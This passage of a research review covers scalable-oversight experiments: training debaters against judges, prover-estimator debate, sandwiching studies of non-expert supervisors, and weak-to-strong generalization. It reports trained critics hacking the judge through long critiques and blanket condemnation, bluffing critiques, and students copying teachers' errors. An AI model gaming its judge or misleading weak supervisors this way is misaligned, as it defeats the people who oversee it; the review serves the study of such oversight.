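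These debaters were still crude. In one published transcript, a fully trained debater repeats a fragment of a quotation dozens of times. The debaters also had to defend whichever answer the experimenters assigned, so the study measures how useful their arguments were to a judge but cannot show whether training would lead a model to give the right answer when it has a choice.

### Training a solver against a critic

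Two teams tested the effects of training debaters to win in 2026, using mathematics problems. In both studies, one model learned to play both proposer and critic from the verdicts of a fixed judge. The researchers used the answer key only to measure results and to train a separate comparison model.

One team used Qwen3-30B as proposer and critic on competition problems, with a much smaller Llama model as judge. The proposer's accuracy rose in every version of the training. As the team had predicted, debate's accuracy was between those of training on the judge's verdict without a critic and training on the answer key. When the judge was as strong as the debaters, the versions' results were hard to tell apart. The published curves come from one run of each version, and the team had put more work into the debate prompts than the baseline prompts.

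Over the same period the judge got worse. In the longer debate format, its agreement with the answer key fell sharply after about 50 training steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct answers. The critic spoke last and had learned to condemn every proposal, even correct ones. The proposer probably kept improving because the training compared several attempts at each problem, so an attempt that the judge rejected slightly less often still ranked higher.

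Kenton and colleagues (2026) found that debate kept the judge reliable for much longer. They attribute the difference to the other team's model having nearly mastered its problems before training. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, could solve 66.7 per cent of the held-out problems itself. The proposer's accuracy started slightly below the judge's and soon passed it.

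The judge reads the solution and the critique, then votes eight times on whether the final answer is right. The proposer's reward is its share of the votes, and the critic's is the remaining share. If six of the eight votes go to the proposer, the proposer gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. The baseline uses the same judge without a critic.

Plain accuracy flatters a judge who accepts everything, and does so more as the proposer improves. Kenton and colleagues therefore use the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely the verdicts follow the truth:

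MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of right answers the judge accepted, TN the number of wrong answers it rejected, FP the number of wrong answers it accepted, and FN the number of right answers it rejected. A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and a judge guessing at random has an MCC of about 0. In the earlier macro-F1 example, the judge who accepts 68 of the 80 right answers and rejects 12 of the 20 wrong ones has an MCC of 720/1,708, or 0.42. The judge who accepts everything has an MCC of zero by convention. The researchers define reward hacking as a fall in the judge's MCC during training.

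| Reward | Runs | Peak accuracy on held-out problems (%) | Later in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdict, no critic | 3 | 72.6 | Accuracy and MCC fall while reward rises |
| Judge's verdict after a critique | 4 | 74.7 | Accuracy holds, and MCC stays stable for much longer |
| Answer key | 1 | 77.3 | Accuracy levels off |

The researchers calculate that debate recovered about 45 per cent of the gap between the baseline and the answer key. The difference in peak accuracy is only two points, and they concede that their statistics overstate its certainty because they counted several attempts at one problem as independent. They put more weight on what happened after the peak. Without an answer key, a developer can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop. A method that stays at its peak accuracy is therefore useful even if that peak is hardly higher.

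Debate also took longer to reach its peak. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two roles stable, and only half of each training batch taught the model to solve problems.

### Keeping the critic in check

The result depended on limiting how much the critic could write. In early runs without a limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards length. The researchers then set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised the critic for exceeding them. They think training with debate will probably lead to judge hacking by default unless designers restrict the players.

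This exploit was easy to notice without an answer key because the critic gave longer speeches and won nearly every time, but a subtler one might not be. The length limits also stop a critic from explaining difficult errors in detail, and those are the errors a weak judge most needs explained.

Instructions mattered much less than rewards. One prompt told the critic to be honest and to confirm correct solutions, and another told it to present the strongest case against the proposer. After training, both critics attacked in the same way. The researchers also told some proposers to give wrong answers. Their accuracy was very low at first, but training raised it to about the same peak as the others reached. An experiment that relies on telling a model to be dishonest therefore tests the judge against behaviour that training may quickly remove. Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild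 test, because they did not try a model that had learned to deceive during earlier training.

They then weakened the judge by removing its hidden reasoning and keeping its replies under 50 words. With this judge, one critique was better than none, and adding a rebuttal was better still, although the rebuttal had not helped with the stronger judge. The weak judge's verdicts became more useful for training even though the critics mostly bluffed and many of their critiques were false.

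The researchers also tried critics that did not learn alongside the proposer, and these did no better than the baseline, or worse. Arcadia Alignment had found that a critic that was prompted but not trained was enough. The results may differ because a proposer trained over many steps can learn what a fixed critic overlooks, while selecting among 50 ready-made answers gives it little chance to do so. The two studies also used different tasks and models, and neither tested this explanation.

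In a separate experiment, the researchers used the answer key to reward the critic. It learned to judge solutions reasonably well when rewarded for judging them correctly, but improved only slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the right verdict. The critic could tell right solutions from wrong ones but had trouble persuading the judge, which may have been too inconsistent or too hard to sway.

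The task may have made this harder, because the judge had to rule on the final answer, and a flaw in the reasoning does not prove that answer wrong. A judge who accepts that a step is faulty may still have to solve the problem, which debate is supposed to make unnecessary.

### Prover-estimator debate

None of these training studies addresses the obfuscated arguments that Barnes and Christiano described, in which a debater hides one false step among many. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed prover-estimator debate for this problem in 2025, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) counts it as theoretical progress. A prover breaks its claim into smaller claims, and an estimator gives the probability that each is true, without having to say where any error lies. The prover then picks the claim on which it thinks the estimator is most mistaken, and the process repeats until a claim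 is simple enough to check.

The protocol's guarantees require claims that can be split into parts in a stable way, so that a small change in the probability of one part doesn't overturn the whole claim. They also require a well-calibrated estimator that responds as well as possible to the prover. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to produce these conditions by training small Llama models on QuALITY. They trained the estimator to lower its Brier score and rewarded the prover for exposing the estimator's errors and reaching correct answers. Stronger models checked the final claims.

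The assumptions failed in practice. The estimator's calibration did not improve consistently, and its accuracy stayed near 60 per cent. The smaller claims drifted away from the claims they were meant to support. The checkers' verdicts were noisy, and the prover's average reward stayed near or below zero. By one measure, training barely changed the prover from its starting version.

Guan and Hou conclude that incentives which favour honesty in theory may not be learnable by this kind of training, and that the failures are structural, not a matter of scale. The first conclusion matches the warning in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*. The second goes beyond their evidence, because their models had 1 to 8 billion parameters, they updated the prover only once for every five updates of the estimator, and their largest model took four days to complete 120 rounds.

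The prover hardly changed during training, so the experiment cannot show what behavior the protocol's incentives would produce. The researchers say their results do not refute the theory. They used short debates with no deliberately hidden flaws, so they did not test whether the protocol prevents obfuscation.

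## What do sandwiching studies measure?

A sandwiching experiment specifies who the supervisors are and what help they may have, but it doesn't specify how they interact with the model, as a debate experiment does for its judge. The supervisors may use any method within those limits to get good work out of the model. Cotra (2021) proposed sandwiching in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* as a way to practise, on existing models, the supervision that much stronger models will need.

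The medical example concerned GPT-3, an early large language model trained on far more text about illness than most people will ever read. It could probably have given better health advice than strangers on Reddit, but it was trained to continue text, and a plausible continuation may not be good advice. The problem was how people with less medical knowledge than the model could get it to use that knowledge, and how they could tell whether they had succeeded. Go programs don't pose this problem because each game is won or lost, and developers can train on the result. Cotra wanted tasks without such a signal, such as giving advice, where training has to rely on human judgement.

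Sandwiching studies use a model whose ability falls between those of two groups of people, so the more capable group can set a standard for judging the other group's supervision. In one of Cotra's examples, software engineers first train a model to write short programs. People who cannot code then try to bring it to the same standard without the engineers' help or any data they produced. A commenter on Cotra's post compared this to drawing up a contract when the business owner knows what it should achieve but no law, and the lawyer knows the law but not what the owner wants. The commenter expected such a pair to usually do worse than an owner who also knows law.

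### Eight people and two question sets

Bowman and colleagues turned the proposal into a research programme with two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts work on the model until they are convinced that it does the task reliably. The experts then compare the result with what the model does under their own careful supervision. In the outer loop, the researchers revise the method and repeat the inner loop until they can say whether any method of that type works and how severe its failures are. They want a method that succeeds in the inner loop on the first attempt, because people supervising a system that outperforms every expert would have nobody to correct them.

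In their own, more modest experiment, participants could talk to the model but not retrain it, and an answer key replaced the experts. The researchers wanted to show that suitable tasks exist, by which they meant tasks where careful people do badly alone but much better with the model's help.

"Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models" used two tests: MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test, with a five-minute limit. QuALITY's stories take 15 to 30 minutes to read, so the time limit alone made competent readers non-experts. Surge AI, a data-labelling company, supplied five people for each task. Each person answered 100 questions with the help of a chat model with 52 billion parameters, then 100 others without it. One person in each group did far better unaided than the other four, and better than the model. The researchers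 excluded these two people, so the published results cover four people per task.

| | MMLU (%) | Timed QuALITY (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model, best prompting method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Person with model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Four people with model, weighted vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

The pairs beat the best version of the model by about ten points on both tasks. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, which no real supervisor would. This seems to have helped them little, since their accuracy rose by only 0.7 per cent on average between the first and second halves of the questions.

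The participants' overconfidence is more troubling. Bowman and colleagues wanted supervisors to be justifiably confident in their answers. When the four participants' combined vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99 per cent, it was right on 81 per cent of MMLU questions and 88 per cent of QuALITY questions. The researchers did not think the method was fit for high-stakes use, partly because participants sometimes accepted plausible but false claims.

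### How a pair can win without any checking

Suppose a person and a model answer ten questions. The person knows the answers to the first five and gets the others wrong. The model gets seven right. When they work together, the person answers the five they know and copies the model on the rest.

| Questions | Person alone | Model alone | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Right | Right | Right |
| 4 and 5 | Right | Wrong | Right |
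| 6 to 9 | Wrong | Right | Right |
| 10 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Total right | 5 | 7 | 9 |

The pair scores higher than either member alone, even though the person has not examined anything the model wrote. It beats the model because the person answered questions 4 and 5 correctly without help. Only question 10 requires oversight, since the person doesn't know the answer and the model is wrong, and the pair fails that question. If a later model also gets questions 4 and 5 right, it scores nine alone, and the pair, which still scores nine, no longer beats it.

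The MMLU figures are close to what this rule would produce. Each question has four options, so if participants either know the answer or pick at random, a score of 57.2 per cent means they know 42.9 per cent of the answers. Copying the model on the remaining 57.1 per cent, where it is right 57.2 per cent of the time, would give a total of 75.6 per cent, and the measured figure was 75.4. The match is this close partly by luck, since the questions people can't answer are probably harder for the model too, and people misjudge what they know. Still, participants could gain this much without scrutinising the model at all.

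For timed QuALITY, the same calculation gives 72.0 per cent, nearly five points below the measured 76.8. Participants' notes suggest the difference came from checking the model's answers against the story. They asked the model for a quotation containing the answer and looked for it in the story, or searched the story for an unusual word the model had used. They could check this way because the evidence was on the screen.

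*Confirmation bias*, by Recchia and colleagues, looked for traces of the copying rule in the original conversations. On MMLU, participants whose final answers were right had sent the model 4.5 messages on average, and those whose final answers were wrong had sent 5.6. In a second dataset from the same team, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. People who reset the conversation to cross-examine the model, a tactic participants had recommended, were also less likely to be right. On QuALITY, conversation length made no difference.

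Recchia and colleagues think participants may have answered the questions they knew the answers to and deferred on the rest. The message counts fit this explanation, but they would also fit participants who checked conscientiously and talked longer about harder questions.

### Taking away what people know

A better test uses questions that people know almost nothing about. For their first study, Recchia and colleagues recruited 192 people online and gave each four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. They picked the questions so that GPT-3.5, when asked directly, got exactly three of each person's four right. Participants knew that the model was right most of the time, and their instructions included questioning tactics that had seemed to work before. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments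 for both answers, much as in double consultancy.

Participants working alone were right 55 per cent of the time, barely above chance. After talking to the model they reached 71 per cent, significantly below the 75 per cent they would have scored by copying its answers (p = 0.007). If we again assume that they either knew an answer or guessed, they knew about a tenth of the answers. Combining these perfectly with the model's would have given 77.5 per cent, only 2.5 points more than copying the model.

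According to the published counts, each of the 192 participants saw one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 of them ended up with the right answer. This added nine points to overall accuracy. But participants ended up wrong on roughly 18 per cent of the questions that the model had got right, which took away about thirteen points.

Not all of the 72 successes came from oversight, either. In 20 of them, the model supported the right answer in the conversation after giving the wrong one in earlier testing. In 40, the participant noticed a contradiction in the model's replies or pieced the answer together from several of them. Participants' own scrutiny therefore produced the right answer on about a fifth of the questions that needed it. The researchers doubt that looking for contradictions would work on a model that deceives competently or makes consistent mistakes.

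Reading both arguments beforehand did not reliably improve overall accuracy (73 per cent against 69). It made people slower to adopt the model's answer, and they were more accurate when that answer was wrong (p < 0.001). The researchers had not planned that last comparison, but its result resembles what Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 with model judges. Under open debate, those judges' accuracy improved mainly where the stronger model was mistaken.

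The study also included a rough attempt at Cotra's original aim of improving the model itself. The researchers showed GPT-3.5 a participant's conversation, told it to imitate that person's way of questioning, and tested it on 72 new questions. No participant's method raised its accuracy by the targeted ten points. The best raised it from 75 to 84.9 per cent and came from someone who held unusually long conversations. The researchers suspect that the long conversations mainly gave the model more chances to reconsider, much as asking it to reason step by step would.

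### Research that made people surer

The second study gave participants more time and access to the web. The researchers hired 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions on similar subjects over several weeks. For each question they gave a probability, read GPT-4's answer, and gave a new probability. Then they searched the web for about 20 minutes and gave a final one. GPT-4's answers were right 75 per cent of the time. Half of the freelancers also received a list of points worth researching, which GPT-4 had written to help them test its answer.

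| Group | People | Right at the end (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's answer, web search, research guidance | 53 planned | 73 |
| GPT-4's answer, web search | 53 planned | 74 |
| Web search only | 10 | 73 |

The differences are negligible, and every group scored about as well as if it had copied GPT-4. The guidance may have been poor, since subject experts judged only about 40 per cent of its suggestions likely to help. The web-only group had only ten members and was not part of the randomised comparison, but two of them scored 90 and 88 per cent, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answer.

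Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after researching it on the web, even when the answer was wrong. This still happened when later participants were offered a $15 bonus for each right answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people treated any detail they confirmed as evidence for the whole answer. For example, an answer about a contract might name the right rule, define it properly and then misapply it, and a web search would confirm the first two steps.

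The participants' research had some value, because they moved further towards GPT-4's answer when it was right than when it was wrong. The design can't prove that seeing the answer first caused the bias, because it had no randomised group who did their research before seeing the answer. Still, the result suggests that a supervisor who is free to investigate, and does so in good faith, may end up with the model's opinion and more confidence in it.

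Recchia and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues that found similar results across 106 experiments on people working with AI systems. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. It tended to beat both when the people were better than the system, and to do worse than the system when the system was better, which is the situation scalable oversight is concerned with.

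### When the user holds the answer

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) adapts the sandwiching design from exam questions to website development. Its users leave the programming to a model. They know roughly what they want but can't write a professional specification or check a long one. The system splits the specification into a tree of small topics. At each topic it asks the user to choose between options or rank them, and accepts "don't care" and "don't know" as replies. It uses the answers to revise the remaining topics and writes the full specification at the end.

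To score the result, the researchers wrote a target specification from each of 37 real websites and calculated the share of its requirements that the generated document met. Models played both human roles, with DeepSeek-R1 as the non-expert, which was given the target specification, and another model as the expert, which marked the documents against a checklist. GPT-5 and Claude were unsuitable for the non-expert role because they would not say "don't care" or "don't know".

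| Model writing the document | No conversation | Free conversation | Tree of small choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

The paper's headline gain of 54 per cent is Gemini's improvement over free conversation, which did worse than no conversation. Compared with no conversation, Gemini gained 19 per cent and Claude gained less than 4 per cent.

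This system is designed solely to pool what the user and the model know, and the score rises as the user shares more information that the model lacks. Sharing information is a real part of supervision that exam questions leave out. But the user never has to notice that the model has told them something false, so the study measures how well a system can draw out a person's wishes, not whether the person could catch it cheating. Real clients also don't have a complete specification in mind. The researchers hired one non-expert for ten cases, and the scores rose as the conversations went on, but there was no comparison group.

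Zhou and colleagues also trained the model that asks the questions, a step Bowman and colleagues had left out. With rewards only for avoiding "don't care" replies, the average score rose from about 0.53 to 0.54. Adding rewards from the expert judge raised it to 0.56. Cotra's rule would exclude this second version, because it uses the expert's judgments in training.

### Is the model still in the middle?

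The gap between non-experts and the model is easy to find and presumably growing, while the gap between the model and experts is closing, at least on the question sets these studies used. In 2022 the best prompting result on QuALITY was 66.9 per cent, against 93.5 for people with unlimited time. Two years later, in Khan and colleagues' two-choice version, GPT-4-Turbo scored 92.5 per cent when it could read the story. The formats differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they leave experts little room to outperform the model. None of these studies measures the gap for models released in 2026.

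An answer key removes the need for an expert who outperforms the model, but the model must still make mistakes for a supervisor to catch. Recchia and colleagues arranged for one in every four answers to be wrong. If a model erred only once in fifty answers, a participant who worked through 48 questions would meet about one error. Copying the model's answers would score about 98 per cent, so no protocol could improve overall accuracy by much. The experimenter could select questions that the model gets wrong, but as models improve, a growing share of these apparent errors will probably come from faults in the questions or the key. Bowman and colleagues found recurring formatting errors in MMLU during their pilots.

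A commenter on Cotra's post suggested creating non-experts by giving capable people too little time or withholding facts they need, as Timed QuALITY does. This can keep non-experts below the model indefinitely, but it doesn't help keep experts above it. The same commenter proposed the less demanding measure of whether people supervise better with a tool than without it. This doesn't require experts who outperform the model, though it still requires some way of knowing the truth.

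The gap between specialists and the model is most likely to remain in the kind of work Cotra began with, such as long pieces of advice or design, where a specialist can still see faults that the model and a layperson both miss. Grading such work takes hours of specialists' time, and studies so far have used answer keys and model judges largely to save that time.

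## What do weak-to-strong experiments measure?

In weak-to-strong experiments, a small model does the supervising, so they need no specialists or other people beyond whoever wrote the answer key. Burns and colleagues ran the original experiments at OpenAI in 2023, on pretrained models from the GPT-4 family. The largest took about ten million times as much computing power to pretrain as the smallest.

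### A teacher, a student and a ceiling

Each experiment splits a task's examples in half. A small model, the teacher, trains on the true labels of the first half and then labels the second half, usually with probabilities instead of a plain yes or no. A large model, the student, trains on the teacher's labels. The ceiling is the performance of a copy of the large model trained on true labels.

All three models take the same test, and the performance gap recovered (PGR) compares their scores:

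PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

A PGR of 1 means the student did as well as if it had trained on true labels. A PGR of 0 means it did only as well as its teacher, and a negative PGR means it did worse.

Suppose the teacher labels thousands of questions about harbour logs and regularly overlooks ships that leave and come back. Burns and colleagues hope that the student will count correctly anyway, because the labels only have to indicate the task. But the student is trained to copy the teacher. With unlimited examples and a perfect fit, it would reproduce all the teacher's mistakes, and the PGR would be zero. A positive PGR therefore depends on the student not learning to imitate the teacher exactly.

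### The results of 2023

Students outperformed their teachers in nearly every setting that Burns and colleagues tried, but by very different margins.

| Task | PGR with plain training | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks, turned into yes-or-no questions | Above 20% even with very weak teachers, often above 50% for the largest students | A term rewarding confidence, which raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest teacher and largest student |
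| Chess puzzles (find the best first move) | Near zero with the smallest teachers, above 40% when teacher and student were close in size | Passing labels up a chain of models of increasing size |
| Predicting which chatbot reply a person preferred | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Extra training on the text of the replies, without the preferences |

The last task is the closest to real practice, because developers use such a model, called a reward model, to score an assistant's replies during RLHF. It also gave the worst results. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF with human-level supervision would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without improvements.

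The confidence term makes the training target for each example a weighted average of the teacher's label and the student's current prediction, with the prediction rounded to 0 (wrong) or 1 (right). Suppose the teacher gives an answer a 0.4 probability of being right, the student's prediction rounds to 1, and that prediction has a weight of 0.75. The target is then 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.85, so training moves the student towards its own prediction even though the teacher's label favours the opposite answer.

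To round the student's predictions to right or wrong, the researchers assumed that half the answers in each batch were right, which was true because they had balanced the data. A developer would rarely know what share of the answers to new questions is right. The confidence term also slightly reduced the student's performance when the student was not much bigger than the teacher.

The benefit of the confidence term has not carried over reliably to other models either. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) used GPT-2 to teach a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. On BoolQ's yes-or-no questions, the student scored 65.9 per cent with plain training, just above the teacher's 64.9. Adding the confidence term lowered its score to 62.2, below the teacher's. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the term raised the student's score from 77.9 to 82.2 per cent.

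In chess, some students with very weak teachers did worse than the same large model without fine-tuning. PGR does not reflect this loss because it compares the student only with its teacher and the ceiling.

### Two reasons for doubt

Burns and colleagues found clear signs that students copy their teachers. When the student was much larger than its teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training examples. Stopping training at the peak would have raised the PGR by about 15 points on the language tasks and 5 on the preference task. But finding the peak requires true labels, a difficulty Kenton and colleagues also met in their 2026 training runs.

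*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar view mathematically. It derives bounds on the student's errors that depend on the teacher's accuracy and calibration, and warns against training the student too long on the teacher's labels.

In experiments by Burns and colleagues, larger students agreed with their teachers' mistakes less often than smaller students did, even though they had more capacity to learn those mistakes. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller models. In a simplified experiment with artificial errors, students also generalised better when the errors were harder to imitate.

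The researchers worry that their experiments may make imitation look like a smaller danger than it will be. Their students had never learned to predict a small language model's outputs, but a future system trained on vast amounts of human writing will probably predict people very well. If a human reviewer always approves code with tidy comments, such a system might easily learn to predict the reviewer's approval instead of judging the code.

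Their other worry is that the student's pretraining text probably contained questions and answers much like those in the benchmarks, written by people who knew the subject. If so, the student had seen good performance before the teacher labelled anything, and the labels only had to get it to draw on what it had already learned. A superhuman system's pretraining text won't contain examples of superhuman performance, because nobody will have written any.

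An experiment with images partly addresses this. The teacher was AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that was right 56.6 per cent of the time, and the students were vision models that had learned from unlabelled images. One student, ResNet-50, reached 60.7 per cent against a ceiling of 63.7, and a better one, ViT-B/8, reached 64.2 against a ceiling of 74.9. Students can therefore beat their teacher without having seen the answers beforehand, at least when sorting photographs into categories.

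### A ratio of small differences

In the image experiment, the more accurate student had the lower PGR, 41.5 per cent against 57.8, because its ceiling exceeded the other student's by more than its accuracy did. PGR measures how much of a model's ability the weak labels brought out, so it can rank students in the opposite order from their accuracy.

The share of the performance gap recovered also doesn't measure the size of the gap. If one experiment gives the teacher, student and ceiling scores of 60, 70 and 80, and another gives 60, 61 and 62, the student recovers half the gap in both.

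| Teacher | Student | Ceiling | PGR | PGR if the student scores one point lower | PGR if the student scores one point higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 70 | 80 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 60 | 61 | 62 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

In the second row, a one-point change in the weak-to-strong score could move the PGR to either 0 or 1. Errors of that size are common. On a test of 1,000 questions, a model that is right 60 per cent of the time has a standard error of about 1.5 points, although part of this cancels out when all three models take the same test. Errors in the other two scores also affect the PGR. If the second ceiling were 61 instead of 62, the PGR would be 1, and at 60 it would be undefined.

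Lang and colleagues found the effect in real data when they trained the same student on SciQ under two different teachers. The student's ceiling was 93.4 per cent.

| Teacher | Teacher's accuracy (%) | Plain training: accuracy (PGR) | Best rival method: accuracy (PGR) | Their own method: accuracy (PGR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 64.7 | 77.9 (46%) | 82.2 (61%) | 83.3 (65%) |
| Qwen-1.8B | 83.8 | 88.1 (45%) | 89.6 (60%) | 90.6 (71%) |

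With plain training, the two PGRs are almost equal, although the student taught by GPT-2 gets 22 per cent of the questions wrong and the one taught by Qwen-1.8B gets 12 per cent wrong. The paper's own method beats the best rival by about one point of accuracy under either teacher. PGR divides that point by the performance gap, which is 28.7 points for GPT-2 and 9.6 for Qwen-1.8B, so the lead in PGR is four points under GPT-2 and ten under Qwen-1.8B. Someone who saw only the PGRs would think the method helped far more with the better teacher.

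Burns and colleagues reported the median PGR across their language tasks, so one task with a tiny gap cannot dominate the result. But the median still gives a task with a two-point gap the same weight as one with a twenty-point gap.

### What the student gets from its teacher

The ceiling, which is the same student model trained on true labels, may be too low, because a small teacher that has studied a task may know things that the large student doesn't. The usual account assumes that the teacher adds no knowledge, so the student could never exceed that ceiling. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested whether teachers add knowledge, using four teachers of 1 to 3 billion parameters and three students of 7 to 9 billion on 15 of the 2023 language tasks.

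They first measured how far each teacher and student made the same mistakes. Accurate models agree often even when their errors are unrelated, the same complication that arose in comparing GPT-4o with human judges, so the researchers built on an existing measure that corrects for chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Their version also uses the models' probabilities and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. A similarity of zero means that the models agree no more than independent models would.

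Students gained more from training on tasks where they were less similar to their teachers. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85. It weakened to −0.35 when the researchers controlled for the accuracy gap between teacher and student, but remained statistically significant. They acknowledge that this doesn't show that similarity causes the smaller gains. Showing that would require making a model less similar to its teacher without making it worse, and nobody yet knows how to do that.

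Goel and colleagues also looked at the questions where the teacher and the ceiling model disagreed. When the teacher was wrong and the ceiling model right, the student was right 71.9 per cent of the time, so training had drawn out knowledge that the teacher lacked. When the teacher was right and the ceiling model wrong, the student was right 42.2 per cent of the time. Goel and colleagues say that this can only come from knowledge passed on by the teacher. That seems too strong. A second model trained on true labels would probably get some of these questions right too, because two training runs of one model rarely make identical errors.

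If the teacher does pass on knowledge, a perfect student would combine it with its own and could score above the usual ceiling. On average, the teachers scored 79.2 per cent, the trained students 82.5 and the ceiling models 86.3. Goel and colleagues put the real ceiling at 89.2. The PGR calculated from these averages is 0.46 with the usual ceiling and 0.33 with theirs, although the students' answers are the same.

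The field uses "weak" loosely. Before any fine-tuning, the students averaged 75.1 per cent, about four points below their supposedly weaker teachers, because the teachers had already trained on the task. Part of each student's improvement is therefore ordinary learning from a more accurate teacher.

In a separate comparison of 130 language models, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. If that continues, a future model will have less to gain from another model's labels. A human teacher's mistakes may well be less like a model's, so the gain from human labels could be larger, but the experiment had no human teachers.

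### What the teacher never sees

In the standard weak-to-strong experiment, the teacher labels the examples before the student has done anything and never reads the student's work, whereas a debate judge reads what the stronger models have written. In the code review example from the beginning of this report, this would mean that the reviewer graded other people's programs and left, and the assistant learned from the grades.

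Weak-to-strong experiments therefore leave out several important parts of debate. The teacher gets no arguments, and no opponent points out errors, so the experiments can't show whether help from a stronger model would improve the teacher's labels. The student isn't rewarded for persuading the teacher, so it has no incentive for judge hacking, which was the main problem when researchers trained debaters to win.

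Even the preference task leaves out this danger, because Burns and colleagues measured how well the student predicted people's preferences but did not train an assistant with it. They list as an open question whether a student with a high PGR would hold up when another model is optimised against it. Until somebody tests that, a high PGR is evidence that poor labels can elicit knowledge from a passive student, but not evidence about a student that stands to gain from a wrong label.

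Weak-to-strong studies measure what a model learns from training on a weak supervisor's labels. Most debate studies take no measurement after training, and inference-only ones end with the judge's verdict. Burns and colleagues regard the two approaches as complementary, because better oversight would improve the labels and better generalisation would help models learn more from them.

*Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024) combines debate with weak-to-strong training. For each question and proposed answer in SciQ, one auxiliary model argues that the answer is correct and another that it is not. After several rounds, the weak model reads both sides' final explanations and labels the answer, and the strong student trains on these labels. The auxiliary models argue about an answer they were given, and the student takes no part in the debate.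 The design can therefore test whether debate produces more useful labels, but not whether a model would argue honestly if it were the one being rewarded.

### The same name for other experiments

Since 2023, researchers have used the term "weak-to-strong" for more and more kinds of experiments. Some keep the basic design but make the teacher's job more realistic. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) point out that people may have to supervise work that is unfamiliar to them as well as difficult. For example, a radiologist who knows one kind of scanner may misread images from another.

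To imitate this, they trained the teacher on ordinary photographs and had it label photographs degraded in 19 different ways. The student learned from these labels and was tested on similarly degraded photographs. For 11 of the 19 kinds of degradation, the student did worse than its teacher, so its PGR was negative. The standard design avoids this problem by training the teacher on true labels from the same task, but a supervisor of superhuman work would not have such labels.

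Jeon and colleagues reduced the problem by giving the student several teachers and letting it learn how much weight to put on each. To keep the student from simply favouring the teacher most like itself, they began training with examples on which all the teachers agreed. In most cases the student gave the most weight to the most accurate teacher, although nothing in its training identified which one that was. However, the teachers differed mainly in their random starting points, and they could all be wrong on some of the examples they agreed on. *EnsemW2S* (2025) also combines several weak models, merging their outputs token by token into one stronger teacher.

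Other studies use the weak labels only some of the time. In Lang and colleagues' selective method, a classifier estimates the probability that the student already knows the answer to a question. If the estimate is above 0.8, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise, it trains on the teacher's label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions. The classifier has to learn from questions with known answers, though these can come from a different subject. Training on the student's own answers may be reasonable if the model has no reason to mislead anyone.

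In *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026), a strong model learns from whole replies written by a weak model rather than from labels of right and wrong. To improve the replies, the method compares the weak model before and after its alignment training and favours the words that the training made more likely. The score is how often the strong model's replies win comparisons on two tests of instruction-following. This measures how well the model has learned a preferred style of answering, and there is no ceiling for calculating a PGR.

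*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) lets the weak model read the strong model's answer, which the 2023 design did not. The weak model writes a critique, and the strong model uses it to revise its answer. On 60 problems from a mathematics competition, critiques from a model that could solve only 40 per cent of them itself raised an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 71.7 to 75 per cent, a gain of two problems. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, single-attempt accuracy rose by only 1.5 points.

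The gains were larger when the strong model had 16 attempts and the researchers counted a question as solved if any attempt was right. With critiques, this score rose from 83.8 to 90.4 per cent on GPQA and from 77.8 to 90.8 per cent on a test of following instructions. But somebody has to know the answer to pick out the right attempt, so these figures measure how often the strong model could produce a right answer and don't show whether a weak supervisor could identify it.

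A control in the same study suggests that much of the improvement on instructions came from revising rather than from the critiques. The control reused critiques that had turned a right answer into a wrong one, and the score was still 88 per cent, ten points above the score with no critique. On GPQA, the same kind of critique led to a slightly lower score than no critique (83.3 against 83.8), so the content did matter there.

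Jin and colleagues then trained the strong model to answer as it would after a good critique from the weak model. They kept only the critiques that led to a correct revised answer, so the training still relied on the answer key.

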